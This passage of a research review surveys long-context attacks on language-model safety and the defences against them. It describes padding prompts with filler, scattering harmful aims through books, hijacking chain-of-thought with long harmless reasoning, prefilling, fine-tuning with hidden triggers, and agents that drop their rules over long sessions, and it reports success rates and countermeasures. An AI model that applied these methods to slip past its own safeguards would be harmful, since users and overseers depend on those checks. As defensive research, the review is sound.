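Unrelated filler, such as web-page code, had much less effect on Llama than text on the topic of the request. The softmax example could explain this if unrelated tokens receive less attention. If each filler token had a tenth of the weight, the harmful words would receive 50% of the attention among 10,000 tokens, instead of the earlier 9%. The researchers propose this explanation but report no measurements of attention. Text on the same topic may also make a request look like ordinary study, which could reduce refusals without any dilution. Kim and colleagues'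 results complicate the matter, because even meaningless placeholder text worked on Llama models when a malicious instruction opened the prompt.

An attacker with a fixed token budget has to choose between longer prompts and more attempts. Shah and colleagues estimated each request's success probability from 100 runs, then calculated the chance of at least one success for different ways of dividing the budget. Some filler was better than none at every budget they tried. With 10,000 tokens, the best length was about 1,000 tokens of filler, which allows nine attempts. With 50,000, it was about 10,000, which allows only about five. The calculation leaves out the effort of writing the filler. It also covers only plain repetition, so it doesn't show that filler would beat the randomly altered requests of Best-of-N jailbreaking.

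### Agents with padded inputs

An agent that works for hours fills its context window with tool results, files and earlier messages. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) imitated this by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools to carry out harmful jobs such as fraud or disinformation. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that poor planning would not hide the effect of length. Each harmful task had a harmless counterpart.

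When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, according to the paper's abstract, but the results section describes the final rate as half the original, which would be about 40%.

Both models became worse at the tasks as inputs grew longer, so the results don't show that long inputs made one safer and the other more dangerous. Grok refused less often, but its score on harmful tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% on harmless tasks and by about two thirds on harmful ones.

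The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals may be confusion rather than caution. A model that can't find its task among 200,000 random tokens may say that it can't help, and a judge may label this a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. Comparing refusals of harmful and harmless tasks at each length would help test this. If, hypothetically, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 5% to 40% while refusals of harmless ones rose from 0% to 35%, the model would be no better at telling the two apart. Greater caution would mainly raise refusals of harmful tasks.

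GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its abilities had declined further. At 800,000 tokens, it scored about the same on harmful and harmless tasks. A refusal rate measured at one length is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave at another.

The other two models kept more of their original behaviour. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1's score on harmless tasks fell by only about 10 percentage points. Up to 50,000 tokens, its score on harmful tasks rose slightly as it refused slightly less often. Its refusals then jumped near the limit of its context window. The early drop in refusals was small, but it is the more worrying kind of change because the model could still do the tasks.

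Some agents also refused only after calling one or more tools, and in Grok the proportion of these late refusals grew with context length. A chat model that refuses after a few sentences has revealed at most those sentences, but an agent may already have sent a message or changed a file.

Performance fell more slowly in both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok when the padding came before the task. This seems to conflict with the results of Shah and colleagues, who got more harmful answers when the long text followed the request. Both findings make sense if text after a request weakens its influence. With 20,000 tokens of readable prose, a model may stop refusing but still be able to write an answer. With far more random text and a task of several steps, it can no longer do the task either. Placing requests last may therefore help a model refuse, but it also preserves the model's ability to do harmful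 work if it complies.

### Harmful aims scattered through a text

Refusal becomes harder when no single passage states the harmful aim. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 AdvBench requests into two to four incomplete pieces and placed them at random points in old books. The pieces either complemented each other directly, formed a chain, or required the model to work out an unstated link. A neutral final question asked the model only to put the information together. For comparison, another version stated the original request plainly at one point in the book.

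A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers report a safety ratio, the share of answers that scored below 5. This includes refusals, but also partly harmful answers and answers that missed the point. On average over 15 models, the ratio for plainly stated requests was 100% without any book text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. For scattered requests it was 55%, 43% and 42%. The table averages the three kinds of scattering for some of the models:

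| Model | Plain request, 64,000 tokens | Scattered, no book text | Scattered, 16,000 tokens | Scattered, 64,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B (reasoning) | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
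| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |

Splitting the request reduced safety more than lengthening the text did. Splitting lowered the safety ratio by an average of 45 percentage points before the researchers added any filler, and 64,000 tokens of filler lowered it by another 13 points, nearly all of it by 16,000 tokens. Length had a large effect on GPT-oss-120b and almost none on Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3-Next appeared safer in longer texts, possibly because it missed some pieces of the request, which would count as safe. Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest example of a model becoming less safe in a long document even when the request isn't split, as its safety ratio fell from 100% to 55%.

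Fu and colleagues scattered harmless aims in the same way to test whether models could still combine the pieces. GPT-oss-20b worked out 95% to 100% of them at every length. Yet for harmful aims with an unstated link, its safety ratio fell from 86% without book text to 40% at 64,000 tokens. The model could evidently find and connect distant pieces, so dilution can't be only a failure to pick out the relevant words. The model seems to fail more easily at recognising the combined aim as harmful than at combining the pieces. But the harmless and harmful aims differed, so the test doesn't show what the model understood in each harmful case.

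GPT-oss-120b was safer when it reasoned more before answering. At low reasoning effort, its safety ratio for scattered requests was 72% without book text and 12% at 64,000 tokens. These figures rose to 91% and 40% at medium effort, and to 92% and 63% at high effort. Extra effort offset much of the effect of length, but even at high effort, more than a third of the answers to the longest prompts were fully harmful.

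The written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b suggests why. At 16,000 tokens and low effort, 72.7% of all its answers came from reasoning that combined the pieces without recognising the harm. High effort cut this to 13.0%. In another 10.0%, the model recognised a problem and gave a warning, but complied anyway. (The reasoning itself also adds text to the context window, which can cause problems of its own.)

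Two published methods of safety training for reasoning models were tested on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One cut the share of fully harmful answers to scattered requests from 66% to 18%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2%. The other cut fully harmful answers to 45% and raised refusals of harmless prompts to 36.4%.

### Rules that fade during a session

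Developers also need to know whether a model keeps following its instructions through a long session when nobody is arranging the text to get a harmful answer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this in 4,416 runs with 12 models. Each model helped to investigate a fault in an invented web application. It read a policy file with eight rules in the second turn and had to write an incident report between turns 5 and 25.

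Three rules required something in every response, and five prohibited something. All concerned format or wording, so that a program could check them without a judge model. They stand in for prohibitions that matter more, such as never revealing a password. The most quoted result, a fall in compliance from 73% to 33% between turns 5 and 16, belongs to one rule in one model, Mistral Large 3. The full results for that model were:

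| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a set word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a set tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use one common word | 100% | 97% | 100% |

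The models kept following the requirements and most of the prohibitions. Only the bans on bullet points and code blocks became much less effective, and both conflict with how chat models usually format a technical report.

Gamage has rule-by-rule data for only three other models. Qwen 3.5 followed the ban on bullet points 60% of the time at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25, but it also left out the closing tag in more than half of its reports from the start. Nvidia's Nemotron showed no steady trend. Gemma 4 31B broke the ban twice in 363 runs and kept every other rule. The difference between prohibitions and requirements therefore isn't a general property of long sessions.

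Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, as the policy file makes up a shrinking share of the text, but another part of the experiment fits this explanation poorly. In some runs the model also received about 10,000 tokens describing tools it didn't need. At turn 5, this lowered Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points from 73% to 50%. But at turns 10 and 13 it made no difference, and at turn 16 compliance was higher with the extra text (43%) than without it (33%). If the amount of text were the main cause, the extra descriptions should have lowered compliance at the later turns too.

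Much of the pattern could instead come from the model copying its earlier responses. A response that includes the incident number gives the model a visible example to follow, but the absence of bullet points is harder to notice. Once the model has used a bulleted list, it can copy that too. This would resemble many-shot jailbreaking, with the model's own earlier answers in place of invented dialogues. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A further test could do so by replacing the earlier answers with fully compliant ones and checking whether compliance still declines.

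Gamage recommends repeating the rules before compliance drops below half, which means at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral, but the experiment did not test such reminders. No figures exist yet for prohibitions with real consequences, which safety training may reinforce, unlike rules about bullet points.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports a similar weakness in its own agents, which were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It says that training them to do this better kept them within their instructions for longer, but gives no measurements.

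### Long conversations in ordinary use

Success rates under attack show what is possible when someone chooses the surrounding text, the position of the request and the number of tries. Nobody chooses these things in an ordinary conversation, so the important figure there is how often the model fails across real users. Ordinary conversations also need different remedies, since a limit on repeated attempts does not help someone in distress who talks to a chatbot for hours and never tries to get around a refusal.

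OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) states that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The statement doesn't report how often this happened, after how many messages, or why.

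OpenAI soon announced that it would pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, because it had found that such models apply safety guidelines more consistently. By October 2025 it had begun rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. It had also updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, and built a test from long conversations chosen because a model was likely to fail in them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI claims "over 95% reliability" for its latest models in longer conversations.

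That figure is hard to interpret because the post doesn't define reliability or give the length of the conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has more exact scores but doesn't break them down by conversation length. On difficult tests about instructions for self-harm, the share of answers without prohibited content rose from 80.5% for the August version of GPT-5 to 89.0% for the October version.

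Later tests are closer to real long chats. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 mostly on very long conversations in which older models had already given bad answers, to see whether it would continue the pattern, as it might if copying is part of the problem. The faster version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on mental health than the October version of GPT-5. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI added simulated users who react to the model's replies, because a fixed script can't show how a conversation would have developed.

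In May 2026 the company addressed a different weakness, in which a message looks harmless alone but not in light of earlier ones. As with Fu and colleagues' scattered requests, the model has to combine information from several places and judge the result. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. For rare, serious cases, a separate model also writes short notes about relevant earlier chats, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. These notes could also reduce dilution, because they state the risk in a few words.

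In the company's internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post gives no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

There is still little independent evidence on reminders in long chats. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 27 conversations of 12 turns with nine invented users who held unsupported beliefs. When the model received regular reminders to stay grounded in fact, judge models rated its endorsement of those beliefs 0.55 points lower, on a scale from −1 to 4, than with no intervention. A single safety instruction lowered the rating by about as much. With only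 nine users, the pilot was too small to rule out a modest benefit from repetition, and its conversations were far shorter than the sessions that prompted OpenAI's warning.

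## Long reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, often totalling thousands of tokens, before the answer meant for the user, so the context can be long even when the prompt is short. The answer follows both the request and the reasoning, so $r$, the chance that it opens with a refusal, depends on both. Reasoning could raise $r$ by letting the model check the request, or lower it by filling the context with other material.

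### Harmless reasoning before a harmful request

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 HarmBench requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model, in a pilot study for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*. The model complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. They also changed the wording of the prompt in the longest condition, so length may not explain the whole rise.

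The main attack places long harmless reasoning before a harmful request. On 100 HarmBench requests, its success rates were far above those of three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models:

| Model | Long harmless reasoning | Best of three earlier attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 65% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 66% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 22% |

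An automated attacker revised its prompts in response to the model's output, so these rates reflect repeated attempts as well as long reasoning. The earlier attacks also differ in wording, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from length. All four models date from 2025 and have successors.

The researchers tested the attack on GPT-5-mini with 50 requests at each reasoning-effort setting. It succeeded on 72% at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. With so few requests, these differences could easily be due to chance, but raising the setting clearly didn't stop the attack.

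To look for a cause, Zhao and colleagues computed a refusal direction for Qwen3-14B. Removing it raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then measured how far the activation at the last input token pointed along this direction, which they call the refusal component. Every request followed the same harmless task, and they cut the reasoning about that task to six lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens.

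As the reasoning grew longer, the refusal component fell for harmful requests, disguised or not, with the largest drop in the late layers. It barely changed for harmless requests, so long reasoning doesn't lower the component equally for all requests. But long reasoning might blur the difference between any two kinds of request, and a control that uses only harmless requests can't rule that out.

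The researchers also compared how much attention the last token of the response paid to the harmful request, $H$, and to the harmless part of the prompt, $P$:

$$\frac{\sum_{t\in H}a_t}{\sum_{t\in P}a_t}.$$

This ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues call the effect refusal dilution, but the simple softmax calculation in the previous section can't explain it, because extra tokens shrink both sums by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. The attention scores must have shifted towards the harmless task, perhaps because the model was still working on it. So the content of the reasoning seems to matter as well as its length.

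They then switched off some of the attention heads in which the ratio fell most, which weakened the refusal component more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did. This result links these heads to the refusal signal, though the test measured the component and not the model's answers.

### A refusal signal that drops at the end

A model can also fail to refuse when its reasoning addresses the harmful request. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse. They applied the probe at each position from the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

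In poorly aligned models, such as smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the predicted chance of refusal rose and then stayed high for most of the reasoning. It dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, in the fixed text that closes the reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which resisted attacks better, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made a poorly aligned model answer at once, the drop shrank and the model refused more often.

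Yin and colleagues conclude that these models intend to refuse until the last moment, but the probe is not strong enough evidence for that. It was trained on refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary answers to harmless chat, so it may partly detect that a request is harmful, and a model can represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

They then estimated how much each attention head raised or lowered the probe's score at the drop, and found a small group that lowered it strongly. Switching off about 3% of heads cut the attack success rate to below 10%, both on plain harmful requests and on requests that disguise their purpose. For two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the rates had been between 19% and 38%. The researchers don't recommend this as a fix, because the same heads may serve other tasks and removing many of them can make the output collapse.

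Their proposed repair is further training on a few well-chosen examples. For each example, they subtract the probe's score at the end of the reasoning from its earlier high level, and keep the examples with the largest drop. From about 40,000 examples they kept 700:

| Model and test | Before | 700 examples | All examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-8B, plain requests | 32.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
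| R1-7B, plain requests | 31.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| R1-8B, disguised requests | 19.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| R1-7B, disguised requests | 38.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The table shows attack success rates. The small set removed most of the failures and lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by about one percentage point or less, compared with two or more for the full set. The other selection methods in the comparison kept at least 5,600 examples. There was no test of 700 random examples, so it isn't clear how much the probe contributed.

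### Changing the activations and the reasoning separately

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how far the written reasoning itself supports a refusal. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 harmful requests, all of which the model refused when left alone. They then steered it away from refusal by shifting its activations along the refusal direction, and varied what happened to the reasoning:

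| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Refusals reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| No | Written earlier under steering | 48% |

Most refusals survived steering when the original reasoning was kept, though a direction taken from the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the request reversed slightly more of them, 43%. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, almost none survived. Even after the steering had stopped, that new reasoning alone reversed nearly half the refusals. The text of the reasoning can therefore keep a refusal in place or help to undo it.

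The 70% is harder to interpret, because the table has no result for removing the reasoning without steering, and that alone might have reversed some refusals. It also seems to conflict with the finding of Yin and colleagues, who also studied this model, that cutting the reasoning short increased refusals. The choice of requests probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused after reasoning, so they removed only reasoning that led to a refusal. Yin and colleagues also shortened reasoning that ended in compliance.

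### Evidence that more reasoning helps

OpenAI reported a more hopeful result in January 2025. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning while under attack, without training the models against the attacks.

Most of the tests had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with many examples of a wrong answer. More examples made the attack stronger, but however many there were, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Attacks that planted instructions in web pages showed a similar pattern. In some arithmetic tests, the attack's success rate first rose with a little reasoning, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's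 pattern.

Longer reasoning made the worst answers to 35 known jailbreaks less harmful, but it gave little benefit against an automated attacker that could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times. The researchers blame ambiguity, because the attacker often removed the sign of bad intent and the model then gave general information that its policy may allow. If they are right, the judge counted some acceptable answers as failures.

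Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other levels:

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

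Longer reasoning slowed the attack but did not come close to preventing it. The number of attempts needed doubled from the lowest reasoning level to the highest. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 22.6 attempts per success would mean each had about a 4.4% chance, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time.

In smaller open models, too, the effect of longer reasoning depends on the kind of attack. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied the reasoning length of 12 models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B, whose prompts told it explicitly to ignore planted instructions, ignored about 75% of them with the longest reasoning, up from 35%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

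Those figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead, longer reasoning looked worse in every test, by 20 to 40 percentage points for harmful requests. Each extra token is another chance to produce something the attacker wants, as each extra attempt is in repeated sampling. Hiding the reasoning from users doesn't remove this risk if an agent calls tools while it reasons.

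### How much the reasoning decides

A newer study suggests that reasoning often affects refusals less than it appears to. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe on the activation at the first reasoning token predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (chance is 50%), whether the final answer would be a refusal. The word at that position was a much less accurate predictor.

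They also cut each piece of reasoning at several points and drew eight answers from each cut. With $q$ as the share of refusals among the eight, they averaged

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 1 when answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After only 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, roughly what a split of 95 to 5 would give. The models did sometimes write sentences that leaned first towards refusing and then towards helping, or the reverse, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

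Turning on reasoning left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where the outcome changed, three models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model both refused more harmful requests and complied with more harmless ones. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also found that Qwen3-8B was less safe with reasoning, with a safety score of 52.0%, compared with 75.6% without it.

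Ri and colleagues observed models' reasoning without altering it, whereas the steering and hijacking studies altered it. Reasoning can therefore strongly affect the answer when someone changes its content, even if it usually follows an early decision. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found a related pattern in four models given 1,000 harmful prompts. Their reasoning seldom became harmful, but when it did, their answers tended to as well.

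### Who controls the reasoning

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who sets the length and subject of the reasoning. In OpenAI's main tests, the defender chose how much the model reasoned, and the task gave it a clear rule to apply. In the hijacking tests, the attacker chose the subject, and most of the reasoning had nothing to do with the harmful request. The same number of reasoning tokens can thus help or harm the defence.

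In OpenAI's experiments, one attack persuaded the model to reason less and worked better than an ordinary many-shot attack, especially on o1-mini. At a given setting, attacks also usually succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model was caught in unproductive loops, although difficult cases could cause both long reasoning and failure. A service could treat unusually short or long reasoning as a warning sign.

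Reasoning probably helps most when the model has something to work out, such as whether a planted instruction conflicts with an explicit rule. Fu and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort improved refusals when a harmful aim was scattered through a text. Plainly harmful requests need little working out, which would explain why extra reasoning had so little effect on them.

A model can mention safety in its reasoning and still judge the request badly. When Ri and colleagues placed a short safety text at the start of Olmo's reasoning, compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. A useful test would compare reasoning about the request with equally long reasoning about something unrelated, and measure both kinds of error.

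A model's earlier training also matters. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust, and reports that model size doesn't explain the pattern. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety wrote more on ambiguous prompts and resisted two automated attacks better than models without reasoning. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training on harmless reasoning problems can weaken a model's protection. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data restored much of the lost protection, including against prefilling, but was less effective against a large collection of varied jailbreaks.

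## Training and decoding methods that extend safety beyond the first tokens

A model with shallow alignment has had little training in recovering once an answer has started harmfully. Developers can train it further to do this, or the software that runs the model can check each answer as the model writes it. Several of these methods stop most attacks that use prefilled answers, but researchers have tested them much less against attackers who make thousands of attempts or fill the context window.

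### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, then the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, then a refusal $r$ that the model learns to produce. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The longer examples read oddly because harmful instructions break off into a refusal, so ordinary training data rarely contains them.

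The training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\right].$$

The first term makes a refusal more likely after a partly harmful answer. The second uses harmless instructions $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$, to keep its ordinary behaviour the same. The team set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful examples, with these attack success rates:

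| Attack | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Usefulness fell only slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

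In the simple model of repeated attempts, recovery training mainly lowers $h$, the chance of harm after an opening that doesn't refuse. The success rate after five prefilled tokens fell by a factor of 15. If $h$ fell as much for ordinary sampling and refusing openings stayed as common, an attacker would need about 15 times as many attempts. The test with varied sampling settings, which made 49 tries per HEx-PHI request, suggests a smaller gain. If all requests were equally difficult, the per-attempt success probability would have fallen from about 1.6% to 0.24%, roughly sevenfold. Either gain helps a service that limits attempts, but only delays an attacker who faces no limit. Beyer and colleagues still got harmful answers from this model to 52% of requests by using GCG and sampling 50 answers per request.

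Much longer prefilled passages also greatly weaken the protection from recovery training, but do not eliminate it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, prefilled Gemma-2-9B's responses with 500 harmful tokens, compared with the 100 tokens that Qi and colleagues used. The model refused 47% to 61% of requests with recovery training, depending on the benchmark, and at most 1.3% without it.

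Fine-tuning the recovery-trained Gemma on harmless instructions for 50 steps cut its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues, however, had found that recovery training made Llama-2-7B-Chat lose less safety under such fine-tuning. Both results could hold if fine-tuning removes a model's ability to recover before its ability to refuse at the start.

### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

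Qi and colleagues' other remedy leaves refusals shallow and protects them where they are. It is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Ordinary fine-tuning can easily change the first few tokens, so the team replaced its loss with

$$-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),$$

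where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. The gradient for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight,

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

The weight starts at 1 and falls as fine-tuning makes the token more likely, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is about 0.02 at positions two to five and 0.89 at later positions. Training therefore soon stops changing the opening but can still change later tokens.

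Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9% under the ordinary loss, but only to 4.6% under the constrained loss. Another attack trained the model to comply only when a request contained a hidden trigger. With the trigger present, the rate was 90.9% under the ordinary loss and 10.9% under the constrained loss. Even fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries raised the rate to 23.4% under the ordinary loss, compared with 3.2% under the constrained loss.

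The constrained models did about as well as ordinarily fine-tuned ones at summaries and database queries. On school mathematics, Llama scored 37.4%, against 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, while Gemma showed no such loss. The method's success supports the diagnosis of shallow alignment, but the method does not help a model recover from an unsafe opening, whether prefilled or sampled by chance.

### Circuit breakers

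Refusal training teaches a model which words to write. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead changed the activations that a model uses to write harmful text. They ran a frozen copy of the original model and the copy in training on the same harmful text, then compared their activations with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\left(0,\;\cos(\text{rep}_{\text{orig}},\text{rep}_{\text{new}})\right).$$

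The cosine is 1 when the two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Minimising the cosine turns the new activations away from those that produced the harmful text. A second loss penalises the distance between the two models' activations on ordinary conversations. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts to weighting both equally.

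Zou and colleagues often removed the request from the harmful training text and kept only the answer. With the request included, a model such as Llama 3 might only activate its refusal, and training would not reach the activations that produce harmful text. They also added examples of refusals to the ordinary data so that the model would still refuse direct requests.

This training specifies no replacement text. When a model with circuit breakers starts to produce harmful content, its activations no longer support a coherent continuation, and the output may turn into nonsense or a refusal. In principle, this can happen at any position in the answer and with any attack. The measured attack success rates fell sharply:

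| Attack | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Direct changes to the input's numerical form | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

With circuit breakers, scores on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, fell by less than 0.1 points out of 10 in both models. A version of Mistral trained specifically against the GCG attack scored 1.6 points below the original Mistral chat model. GCG succeeded against that version 7.8% of the time, but another attack, which rewrites requests, succeeded 68.7% of the time. Circuit breakers therefore generalised better to attacks absent from training.

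In later tests, Best-of-N jailbreaking still succeeded on 52% of requests after 10,000 attempts, so random variation could still produce harmful activations. *ShallowDefend* includes a comparison with X-Boundary, a related method that also trains on activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, X-Boundary gave safe answers in 97.9% of automated multi-turn attacks based on AdvBench, but in only 52.0% of attacks written by people.

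### Inserting the assistant header again

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed format, in which a few tokens, called the assistant header, mark where its answer begins. In safety training, refusals come right after this header. Any-Depth Alignment, a method by Zhang and colleagues, inserts the header again in the middle of an answer. This prompts the model to start a new answer with the harmful text already in its context, and it then often refuses. The method does not change the model's weights and has two variants.

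In the rethinking variant, the software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the answer so far. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user receives the refusal and the answer ends. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

In the probe variant, the software adds the header but generates no further text. A linear classifier reads the activation at the inserted tokens and stops the answer if it detects harm. Zhang and colleagues trained this probe on 30,000 conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens. On separate conversations it was over 99.5% accurate, much better than a probe on the latest ordinary token. The header readings also separated harmful from harmless conversations more clearly later in the answer, when there was more harmful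 text to judge.

To test great depths, the team fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, then used up to 2,500 of these tokens as prefilled openings. At every depth and in every open model family tested, the probe variant stopped nearly all the answers. The results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens cover four benchmarks:

| Defence | Harmful answers refused or stopped | Refusals or flags on harmless XSTest prompts |
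| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% to 1.3% | 14.0% |
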